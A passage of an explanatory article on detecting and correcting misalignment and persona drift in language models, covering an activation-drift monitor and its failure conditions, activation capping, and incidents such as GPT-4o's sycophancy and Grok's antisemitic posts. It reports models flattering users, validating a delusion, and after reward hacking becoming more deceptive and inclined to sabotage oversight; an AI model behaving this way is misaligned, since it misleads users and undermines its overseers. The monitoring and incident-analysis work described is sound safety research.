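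Other researchers use or recommend the same control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight misaligned behaviours, pairs each harmful fine-tune with a matched benign one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recommends matched benign runs for tracking other internal measures through training.

### Where the monitor failed

The monitor depends heavily on the conditions of its calibration. Nghiem and colleagues changed these conditions in several ways.

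When the researchers used full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, instead of LoRA, the monitor missed 21.7 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. It still usually gave dangerous checkpoints higher predictions than safe ones, but many of the predictions fell below 6 per cent. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within ten with full fine-tuning. A lower alarm threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9 per cent, but the researchers could find that threshold only by looking at the test results.

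A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models gave opposite results on two models with 14 billion parameters. It caught every dangerous checkpoint of Phi-4 but missed all 55 from Qwen 2.5 14B. An engineer could not have predicted the second result from the first. Recalibrating the monitor on Qwen 14B's own training runs reduced the misses to 16.4 per cent.

When the model was already misaligned before fine-tuning, the monitor never raised an alarm. The drift vector starts at zero whatever the model's initial tendencies, so it measures the change in a trait, not its level. Recalibration didn't solve the problem. At a danger line of 10 per cent, for example, the recalibrated monitor flagged every safe checkpoint.

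Harmless drift can build up over a long training run. In runs of 626 steps on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69 per cent of safe checkpoints. Adding the step number and the average rate of drift, and calibrating on a long harmless run, reduced false alarms to between 0 and 2.8 per cent, depending on the model. The revised alarm missed no dangerous checkpoints in a matching set of harmful runs.

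The calibration runs must also include enough dangerous checkpoints. When Nghiem and colleagues left out all the datasets of harmful advice, the monitor still missed only 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, three of the four models had almost no dangerous examples left, and the overall miss rate rose to 68 per cent. A company must therefore deliberately train some misaligned versions of its model before relying on such a monitor.

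### What an alarm means when danger is rare

In the main test, 46 per cent of checkpoints were dangerous, and 213 of the monitor's 218 alarms were correct. Most companies don't train on risky financial advice, so far fewer of their checkpoints are probably dangerous.

Suppose that 1 per cent are. Among 10,000 checkpoints, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags about 98 of them. It also flags 2.0 per cent of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 198. Only 98 of the 296 alarms are correct, or about one in three. In general, if *p* is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous ones missed and *f* the share of safe ones flagged, the share of alarms that are correct is

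*p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The answer falls quickly as danger becomes rarer, especially for the "evil" vector with its higher rate of false alarms:

| Dangerous checkpoints | Correct alarms, seven directions | Correct alarms, "evil" vector |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 98% | 77% |
| 10% | 85% | 30% |
| 1% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.4% |

A monitor is still useful when two in three of its alarms are false, provided an alarm only triggers a test. In the example where 1 per cent of checkpoints are dangerous, the company would run behavioural tests on 296 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and miss two dangerous ones. An alarm alone is not enough reason to discard a week's training.

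The calculation assumes that the error rates will be the same in the company's own training. The false-alarm rate might be lower there, because all the false alarms in the main test came from runs that were about to become dangerous. It could be much higher if the company's training runs are longer than the calibration runs.

### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Wang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance, and misaligned answers became more common as training went on. In their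 written reasoning, the models sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. Models rewarded for wrong advice did this much more often than those rewarded for correct advice, so a company could monitor the reasoning as well as the activations.

When models in the same study learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. A monitor that predicts one overall rate of misaligned answers might miss this narrower change.

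*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) offers a different signal for cheating, the similarity between the main directions of the weight changes at steps 20 and 80 of training. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was about 0.8 in a run without cheating and about 0.2 lower in a run where the model learned to cheat. The method uses weights instead of activations along trait directions, so it doesn't show whether the seven readings would work in reinforcement learning.

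A separate problem is that the monitor was tested on models far smaller than those in which insecure code seems to cause emergent misalignment most reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice raised misalignment in all 12 models. Some of that increase may be close to what the models were taught, since the test included questions about harm and safety.

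Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment from training on insecure code appeared late. The last checkpoint before it appeared had already learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average, so a company that stopped there would lose little. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful about stopping early, because their Qwen model kept improving at the task after misalignment began. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with medical advice, no checkpoint had learned 90 per cent of the task without becoming misaligned. Monitoring would still catch the problem at its onset, but the previous checkpoint might not be good enough to use.

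### Using alarms to trigger behavioural tests

Suppose the company fine-tunes its chatbot on 6,000 replies by professional coaches to improve its business advice. Coaches tend to be encouraging, so the company worries that the chatbot will become more flattering in general. The company should first measure the starting model's behaviour, because the monitor can't detect a tendency the model already has. It then needs a regressor calibrated on the same model, with the same training method and runs of similar length.

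To compare, the company can fine-tune a second copy on the same 6,000 plans with candid replies. If the sycophancy reading rises equally in both copies, the likely cause is something they share, such as training on business plans. If it rises only in the copy trained on the coaches' replies, the content of those replies is the likely cause. The company should then check whether the chatbot has also started praising weak essays and agreeing with mistaken medical claims. It should run each fine-tune more than once.

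When the monitor raises an alarm, the company should put the same questions to that checkpoint and the matching one from the candid run, with reasoning both on and off if the chatbot has that setting. Seventy-two answers are too few for this, because at a true rate of 6 per cent their standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 600 independent answers.

The company should also test the final checkpoint, even if the monitor has raised no alarm. The test takes little compute compared with the training, and without it the company would not find out if the monitor had failed as it did on Qwen 14B.

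## Tracking drift within a conversation

Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from its usual assistant character within a conversation. A checkpoint that passes every test before release can still behave differently in its fifteenth reply than in its first. Unlike disposition drift, persona drift leaves the weights unchanged, and it ends with the conversation unless the software stores notes from that conversation.

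Tests that score only a model's first reply can't detect persona drift. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, points out that many harmful behaviours first appear later in a conversation. It therefore includes 229 real conversations that start without harmful behaviour but show it in a later turn.

### A direction for the assistant character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant character inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They compared the default assistant with hundreds of other characters, rather than comparing two opposite instructions as in the recipe for a trait direction.

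The researchers chose 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model discarded the replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also had each model answer the questions as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for this default assistant minus the average for all the roles.

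The model's activations resemble those of the default assistant when their projection onto this axis is high, and those of a typical character when it is low.

The axis seems to reflect a distinction that matters within the models. Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which the roles differed most ran from characters like the ghost and the bard to the reviewer and the consultant. The roles fell in nearly the same order in all three models, and the default assistant was close to one end. Steering along the axis also changed behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. With its activations pushed away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

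A low projection doesn't identify which character the model has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, although they would give Maya very different advice. A high projection doesn't rule out flattery either, since "supportive" and "diplomatic" are among the traits closest to Llama's default character. A chatbot could praise Maya's hopeless plan while staying in character as an assistant, so a company worried about flattery would also need to track a flattery direction.

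The later study *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar direction between the assistant and role-play, but used it only as a measuring scale and did not claim it was the assistant's only direction. This is consistent with Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that many directions can steer a model equally well.

### Which conversations move the model

To see how the projection changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and the philosophy of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the simulated user. The models they were studying had no system prompt.

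The projection fell slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the assistant's usual range. It ended much lower in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

The researchers then grouped the user messages by meaning. High projections followed technical questions and requests for practical instructions or edits to a text. Low projections followed messages that disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked it to write in a particular literary voice.

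In one of the conversations, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but its projection fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." It then called the user a pioneer, which is more dangerous flattery than praising a business plan.

The users were simulated, though people checked that the transcripts sounded natural. None of the three models was a frontier model, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering.

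### Low readings and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues separately tested whether a model far from the assistant end is more likely to do harm. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, each with its own projection. They then tested every pairing of an opening with one of 440 harmful follow-up questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack.

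The lower the projection of the opening reply, the more often the model gave harmful answers next. The correlation ranged from .39 to .52 in size across models, so the projection accounted for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harmfulness. Openings at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far from it led to anything from very few to many, depending on the role.

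The result is only limited evidence that a state persists. The instruction to play a demon was presumably still in the context when the harmful question arrived, so the model could have simply followed it again. The openings were also deliberate role-play, and the correlation might differ for a model that had drifted over a long conversation about someone's divorce.

### The latest message and the previous position

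If persona drift were like a mood, the model's position in one reply would influence its position in the next. Lu and colleagues came close to testing this. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and tried to predict the model's position in each reply from the message alone. The messages explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the model's position, but only 10 per cent of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, and much less on where it was before.

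This pair of figures helps show whether a message sets a chatbot's position or shifts it from where it was. Suppose two chatbots both normally have a projection of about 8, and Maya writes that she is exhausted and close to giving up. The message sends the first chatbot to 3 wherever it was before, so it moves by 5 if it was at 8 and doesn't move if it was already at 3. Someone who reads the message can predict this chatbot's position but not its movement. The same message lowers the second chatbot by 1, from 8 to 7 or from 3 to 2, so a reader can predict the movement, but the position also depends on everything that came earlier. The models in the study look more like the first chatbot.

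People's moods carry over to some extent from one moment to the next, which psychologists call emotional inertia. *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics* explains that they measure it by how well a person's rating of a feeling predicts their next rating of it. In the two studies in *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being*, with 100 and 202 participants, the slope of this prediction ranged from about 0.15 to 0.40. At a slope of 0.4, someone who is 10 points more anxious than usual at one rating will be, on average, about 4 points more anxious than usual at the next. In *Daily emotional inertia and long-term subjective well-being among people living with HIV*, carry-over from the day before explained 25 per cent of the day-to-day variance in negative emotions and 22 per cent in positive ones.

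The regression doesn't establish that models have no such inertia, because a user's latest message depends on the conversation so far. People who are discussing their grief in the ninth turn usually still are in the tenth, so a message about grief is also evidence of what the earlier messages were like. It may predict a low projection partly because those messages had already lowered it. The regression didn't include the model's previous position, so it can't separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of the earlier ones.

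A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that

position = *a* × previous position + effect of the latest message + chance,

where *a* is the carry-over. Successive messages have similar effects, and this similarity fades steadily over later turns. Two quite different chatbots then give almost the same results:

| | No carry-over (*a* = 0) | Carry-over of *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the effects of successive messages | .55 | .70 |
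| Variance in position explained by the latest message | 65% | 65% |
| Variance in movement explained by the latest message | 10% | 11% |

The published figures are therefore compatible with both no inertia and as much inertia as the people in the two studies showed. Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities by keeping the latest message fixed and changing what came before it.

### The same question after different histories

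*ContextEcho* used this design on long coding sessions. Its researchers copied a session at 12 points and asked each copy the same questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. They discarded each copy afterward so the questions couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner.

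After the real session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler. Typically, a model went from saying it had no preferences to naming Python. So the conversation history affects the answer even when the latest message is identical.

The effect was often present at the earliest point measured and stayed about the same for the rest of the session, whereas a worsening mood would build up. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a comparable effect, so it didn't depend on the particular course of events. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed it how to answer restored the usual manner in nearly all the models the researchers tried it on. The researchers measured behaviour, so the results don't show where the models were on the Assistant Axis.

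Sofroniew and colleagues found a likely mechanism in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it two messages about a couple's anniversary party that differed only in whether the marriage had been going really well or really badly. In the later layers, the activations differed even on the identical words about the party. The difference became large again just before the model replied.

The researchers also searched for a direction that would show a speaker's lasting emotion at every token, even where the emotion didn't affect the text. Their best candidate did well on conversations like those used to build it, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. They suggest that if the model represents a lasting emotion at all, it may do so in stored activations from earlier text, which it retrieves when they are relevant. This fits the experiment in which Beckmann and Butlin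 changed Qwen's description of itself by editing its stored activations.

On this account, a model's state is more like the result of a lookup than a mood. A conversation about spreadsheets can return a chatbot to its usual range, but Maya's earlier distress can still affect a later reply if her next message makes it relevant again. One of Lu and colleagues' examples shows both effects. They told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped at once. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, the projection returned to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, after consistently answering such requests earlier. It had only partly recovered, since the three models gave harmful answers to such questions in fewer than 5 per cent of cases when they weren't told to play a character.

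How a conversation drifts also depends on the weights. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics with copies of themselves for 20 turns. The conversations began alike, but each model's conversations settled into their own region, measured by the meaning and style of the text. Selected debates ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them. When two different models debated, each pulled the other towards its own region, but unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A model's tendency to drift in a certain direction with a certain kind of partner may be a conditional trait, although a single drifted reply is a state.

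### Keeping the projection above a floor

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift while the model writes. Unlike ordinary steering, their method, activation capping, changes the activations only when the projection falls below a set floor:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection, and *τ* is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2. Subtracting −2 times *v* adds 2 units along the axis, which brings the projection up to 5. If the projection is 6, the minimum of 6 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the activations stay the same.

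In a model with two activations per token, suppose the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (5, 0), so the projection is 3. To raise the projection to 5, capping adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (6.2, 1.6), and 6.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 5. Capping doesn't change the component at right angles to the axis, so the model should keep most of what it was computing about the subject of the conversation.

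The researchers had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the floor close to the default assistant's average projection, so it would presumably also raise the projections of many ordinary replies, though usually by a small amount.

The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60 per cent with the best settings, though Anthropic's own summary of the study says roughly 50 per cent. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and reported the best, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

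They measured the reduction on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. If the rate starts at 80 per cent, a 60 per cent reduction leaves it at 32 per cent.

The evidence on whether capping reduces unintended drift consists of a few replayed conversations. The researchers resent the simulated users' original messages with capping switched on. Qwen no longer encouraged the user who thought it was conscious, and in other conversations the models suggested that lonely users seek out other people. But the simulated users had written those messages in reply to the uncapped model. A real person talking to the capped model would have received different replies from the first turn and might have responded differently.

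### One low reading in a deployed chatbot

Lu and colleagues suggest that companies could one day use the axis to monitor conversations as they happen, and Anthropic has released a demonstration that shows visitors the projection while they chat. A warning might come before the user sees a reply. In a test with only eight prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings at the last token before the reply correlated at .87 with readings during the reply.

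Suppose a chatbot's projections are usually about 8, and one reply to Maya has a projection of 3. The company can conclude that the chatbot's activations during that reply were more like those it has when playing a fictional character than they usually are. Maya may have asked for a bedtime story told by a pirate, in which case nothing is wrong. Or she may have confided that she is too worried to sleep, or pasted in a prompt designed to get around the chatbot's rules. The company's own system prompt may also have given the chatbot a playful personality, which would lower its projections with all users.

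A low reading alone doesn't show that the reply was harmful or flattering, so a person or another model has to check the reply itself. The next reading may not be low, since a question about spreadsheets might immediately return the chatbot to its usual behaviour. Showing that the chatbot's weights had changed would take averages over many prompts.

Several low readings in a row are stronger evidence than a single one that something is keeping the chatbot out of character. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, looked for such runs using only the text of replies. They built detectors for eight risky behaviours, including claiming to have emotions and encouraging the user to become attached, and applied them to 6,237 replies from 705 conversations in a study of chatbots and delusions. Once a behaviour appeared, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear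 in the next reply. The researchers consider a single detection insufficient evidence of psychological harm, and they tested the detectors on collected datasets rather than a live service.

Runs like these don't prove that one reply causes the next. Suppose one user in ten keeps asking a chatbot about its feelings, and the chatbot claims to have emotions in half its replies to these users and in none of its replies to anyone else. If all users send the same number of messages, it makes this claim in 5 per cent of its replies overall. After one such claim, the chance of another in the next reply is 50 per cent, ten times the overall rate, even though no reply has influenced any other. Akpinar and colleagues did not adjust for what the users wrote.

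Their work also suggests a way to reduce the compute needed. A lightweight classifier screens every reply, and a language model judges only those the classifier flags. On about 10,000 replies from ordinary conversations, this required 97 per cent fewer calls to the judge than checking every reply. A company with access to its model's activations could use the projection as the first check.

The company can test whether Maya's latest message or the earlier conversation produced the low reading by copying the conversation, as *ContextEcho* does, and asking the copy a routine question about spreadsheets. If the reading returns to about 8, her latest message was probably responsible. If it stays near 3, something earlier in the conversation is still affecting the chatbot. The company should also ask the same question in an empty conversation, because a reading of 3 there would mean Maya's conversation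 wasn't the cause.

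## Deciding whether a deployed model needs intervention, and which

Suppose a company updates its chatbot by replacing the weights and adding "be encouraging" to the system prompt. Within three days, several users have posted screenshots of the chatbot's absurd praise. The company has to decide whether to act, how quickly, and whether to change the weights, the prompt or something else.

### Confirming and dating the complaint

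Users post the replies that shock them, so screenshots don't show how often a chatbot flatters. The company should ask it fresh questions in new conversations, some about weak plans and some about good ones. If 14 per cent of 400 replies are flattering, the true rate probably lies between 10.6 and 17.4 per cent. Flattery that common is worth investigating, though it may not be new.

Good results in the fresh conversations show only that a chatbot works under the conditions tested, so those conversations have to resemble the ones users complained about. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to a fault that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. When a user resumed such a session, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning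 on every turn instead of once. A tester who opened a new session for each question would not have seen the problem, and Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce it at first.

Next, the company looks for the day the behaviour began. If its privacy rules allow, it can take stored replies from before and after the update and have one judge score them all in random order. It then compares that date with a log of all its changes, including server changes that nobody expected to affect behaviour. If the chatbot has flattered at the same rate since its release, the tendency is chronic and Tuesday's update didn't cause it.

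The company should also replay the conversations on the earlier version, with the old prompt and settings, and collect several replies to each. In a long conversation, the transcript contains the new version's flattering replies, and the old version may continue in the same tone. Replaying only Maya's opening message avoids this but leaves out anything that built up later, so the company should try both methods.

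### Swapping the weights and the prompt

If the earlier version flatters much less, something in the update is responsible. Because the update changed both the weights and the prompt, the company tests all four combinations, with 400 independent questions for each. These are the invented rates of flattery:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 8% | 13% |
| New weights | 9% | 14% |

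With the old weights, the new prompt adds 5 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* questions each is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*).

The standard error of the difference between 8 and 13 per cent is about 2.2 points, so the 95 per cent interval for the prompt's effect is about 0.8 to 9.2 points. Under the old prompt, the new weights add 1 point, with an interval of about −2.9 to 4.9 points.

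The second interval includes zero, but a change in the weights could still have added nearly 5 points, as much as the prompt seems to have added. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 1-point effect, the company would need about 12,000 questions for each combination.

Averaging each effect over both rows or both columns makes the estimates more precise without new data. They stay at 5 points for the prompt and 1 point for the weights, but their intervals narrow to (1.9, 8.1) and (−2.1, 4.1).

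The company should restore the old prompt, which should lower the rate from 14 to about 9 per cent, and then check the result on new questions. Rolling back the new weights alone would have left the rate at 13 per cent, though an engineer who knew only that it had risen from 8 to 14 per cent might have blamed the weights because they were the larger change.

In this example, the prompt has the same effect with either set of weights. Suppose instead that the rates were 8 per cent for the first three combinations and 14 per cent when both were new. Neither change would do harm alone, so a company that tried each separately on the old system would approve both. Even in the original example, 400 questions per combination can't entirely rule out such a combined effect. The estimated difference between the prompt's two effects is zero, but its interval extends about 6 points either way.

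In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI tested Grok's instructions by removing parts of them and blamed three lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. But Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and that the underlying model was at fault, Maginative reports. Both explanations could be partly right, since an instruction to be blunt may be harmless in one model but produce messages like these in another. Testing the same three lines on a different model would have helped to settle the dispute.

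Once the company knows that the prompt matters, it can remove the new lines one at a time. Anthropic did this with Claude Code after adding an instruction to keep answers short on 16 April 2026. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing. When engineers removed individual lines and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed that the instruction lowered quality by 3 per cent for two models. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April and says that it reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

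The company should run all four combinations both with reasoning on and with it off, because reasoning hid most of the drift in one of Kaplan's fine-tuned models. This doubles the number of replies from 1,600 to 3,200. The reasoning setting itself may also have changed. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

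### Working without the old version or the activations

An outside evaluator often learns of a problem after the provider has withdrawn the old version. The best substitute is a set of replies saved from that version, which one judge can score together with new replies to the same questions.

Ordinary work logs can also help. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her saved Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the assistant had moved from researching a problem before editing code to editing first, and that it reasoned less. These symptoms closely match the faults Anthropic later described. Logs like these can show when behaviour changed, but not whether the model or its configuration caused the change. The user's tasks may also have changed over the same months.

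The evaluator can still compare products that share the same weights. Anthropic's API, through which other companies use its models, had none of the three Claude Code faults. If a model does well through the API and badly in a product, the product's configuration is a more likely cause than the weights. The API also lets the evaluator write the system prompt and change it line by line.

Without old replies for comparison, nobody can tell whether the chatbot has become worse. But the company may not need to know that before acting. If a 14 per cent rate of flattery is unacceptable in a product that advises people on their savings, it is unacceptable whether or not the rate has risen.

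None of these steps requires reading the model's activations. Activations can help an engineer choose which versions or conversations to test, but the tests use the model's replies. xAI and Anthropic both found which instructions were responsible by changing the text and watching what the model did.

### Judging how many people are affected, and how badly

If the chatbot handles 200,000 business plans a day, the 5 percentage points added by the prompt amount to about 10,000 extra flattering replies daily. People should read a sample of them and grade their likely consequences. Most may only raise someone's hopes briefly, but a few could encourage a user to borrow against their house.

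A random sample is a poor way to find rare, grave cases. If raters find none in *n* replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For 400 replies, that is 0.75 per cent, or about 1,500 grave replies a day if the chatbot sends 200,000. The company should search for such cases directly, by reading user reports, screening conversations about health and debt, and testing the chatbot with distressed users.

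How urgently the company must act depends on how much harm the chatbot will do before the company intervenes. The harm in one day is the number of conversations multiplied by the share that go wrong and by the average harm in each of those. How long the behaviour has already lasted doesn't affect the total. Irreversible harm should weigh especially heavily, because a later correction won't help the person who suffered it.

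A faulty update to Grok went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 and brought old instructions back into use. xAI disabled the chatbot after 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. By then Grok had praised Hitler in public. The fault was a temporary one in the configuration, but it was serious enough that xAI would have been right to switch the chatbot off within minutes, before anyone knew the cause.

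A much less important habit of OpenAI's models lasted much longer. Starting with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal favoured metaphors with creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins.

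OpenAI measured the habit during training with and without the personality's prompt to see whether it appeared only with the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so the tendency was in the weights. It also persisted across versions, partly because OpenAI had trained on text its models had written. The habit is a trait by the usual tests, but OpenAI could safely take months to investigate it.

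A mild, lasting tendency can still be urgent if it reaches enough people. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, and a slight push towards bad decisions could do a great deal of harm at that scale. The urgency comes from the total harm per day, so a tendency of the same size that began yesterday would be just as urgent. Persistence matters more to the choice of remedy. Months of retraining may be worthwhile for a tendency that would otherwise last for years, but not for a fault that will end when someone deletes a line.

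When the first complaints describe grave harm, a company should make a rough estimate on the first day rather than wait for a careful one. It should limit the damage if necessary, and refine the estimate once it knows how often the behaviour occurs.

### Matching the remedy to the carrier

The quickest way to limit harm often differs from the lasting repair:

| Carrier | Quick measure | Lasting remedy |
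|---|---|---|
| Weights | Roll back to an earlier version, or add a corrective prompt | Retrain and test the new version |
| Configuration | Restore the earlier prompt, setting or serving software | Correct the fault and test later changes on the live system |
| Context | Start a new conversation or delete the stored note | Limit drift within conversations and store more accurate notes |
| Chance | None for a single reply | If the rate is too high, change the weights or configuration |

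A rollback works only for an acute regression, because a chronic tendency is present in earlier versions too. Rolling back also removes any improvements made by the update being reversed.

A corrective prompt can reduce a tendency in the weights without removing it. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblin references, so it used the instructions for its programming tool, Codex, to tell the model to avoid mentioning such creatures. For later training, it removed the reward that encouraged the references and filtered the data. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins. A company that relies on a prompt like this needs to include it in every product that uses the weights.

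Retraining takes longer and can make a model worse in other ways, so the company should test much more than the behaviour that drew the original complaint. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, that was meant to give shorter answers with less flattery. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model.

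After the change, the model's score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on a separate mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new version's standard error on the mental health test was about 0.97 points. If the old version's was similar, the drop is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, which chance alone would seldom produce. OpenAI's announcement didn't compare flattery before and after the change, so outsiders can't judge whether the benefit was worth the lower scores.

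When a problem builds up in the context, a company can end or restart very long conversations, remind the model of its role, or cap its activations. But removing context can also cause problems. The Claude Code fault deleted reasoning that the model still needed, and Anthropic fixed it by keeping that reasoning.

### OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was flattering users, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

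The sycophancy's onset was easy to date, and the model's training had changed, so going back to the earlier version was a sensible remedy. OpenAI also changed the prompt, so users' later experience couldn't show how much each measure had helped. It was reasonable to accept that uncertainty in order to act quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and one user wrote on Reddit that the chatbot had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

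OpenAI had missed the problem before release because none of its tests measured sycophancy. The tests it did run looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the trial had gone well. Measuring whether users like the replies is a poor check for flattery, since people may like being flattered.

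The suspected cause resembles the invented case in which two individually harmless changes cause harm together. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that, together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing the combined changes for sycophancy would have been the surest way to find this out.

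The rollback reversed the regression, but GPT-4o's older tendencies remained. OpenAI later said that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor, and it has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that GPT-4o was associated with several cases of serious harm after lengthy conversations. The newspaper counted at least seven suicides linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Other AI models were also implicated in some of the cases it described, and such links don't establish that the chatbot was the cause. If long conversations did contribute, restoring the previous weights could not have fully solved the problem.

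### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes them to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models:

| Fault | Began | Remedy |
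|---|---|---|
| The system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long contexts | 5 August | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| A faulty setting sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | 25 August | Reversed on 2 September |
| New sampling code sometimes discarded the most probable next token | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Reversed for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September |

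Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The company didn't immediately connect the two. Even if it had, the date would have been misleading, because the routing fault had begun more than three weeks earlier. Reversing the traffic change would have helped most users but left the original fault in place.

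The routing fault also shows why a company should count users as well as requests. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. But about 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If a fault affects each request independently with probability *q*, the chance that someone who sends *n* requests encounters it is

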